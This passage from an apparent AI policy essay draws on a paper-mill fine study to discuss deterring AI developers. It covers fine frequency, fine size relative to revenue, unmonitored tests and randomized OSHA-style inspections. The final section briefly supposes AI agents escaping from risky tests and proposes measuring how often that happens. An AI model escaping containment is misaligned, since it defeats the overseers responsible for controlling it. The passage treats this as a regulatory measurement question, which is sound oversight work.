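AI developers watch what happens to each other, so a fine on one would presumably get the attention of all of them. That part of the paper mill result may carry over well. The regulator's reputation would be harder to maintain. If regulators fined five AI developers at the same rate as the mills, they would issue one fine about every 16 years, and the effect on the mills had already weakened considerably by the second year. A regulator of so few companies would have to penalise a much larger share of violations, or use inspections and publicity in the years between fines.

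The mills also had to measure their discharges every month, whether or not anyone suspected a violation. AI developers have no equivalent measurement. If the state fines a developer for an unmonitored test, the developer might monitor the next test or hide it from outsiders. Either response would reduce the number of known violations, so to tell them apart a researcher would need data that the developer does not control, such as records of break-ins that the victims detect themselves.

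### Small fines and expensive precautions

The mill study offers some support for low penalties. Fines averaged $48,000, which would have been 0.024 per cent of sales for a mill selling $200 million a year, and fines of that size seem to have worked. California's $1 million maximum would be a smaller share, 0.002 per cent, for a developer with $50 billion in revenue.

But the mills could often avoid violations with better maintenance and closer attention, which cost relatively little. The study is therefore not evidence that a small fine would persuade a developer to take an expensive precaution.

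### How regulators could get better evidence

A regulator could produce direct evidence on AI by assigning inspections at random, as OSHA has done. If five developers each ran 200 risky tests a year, inspectors could examine a random selection of those 1,000 tests without warning. The regulator could then compare how often AI agents escaped from inspected and uninspected tests. Developers might become more careful in all their tests once inspections began, so the comparison would probably understate the benefit. Starting inspections at different companies in different months, in random order, would reduce that problem, but with only five companies the result would still be rough.
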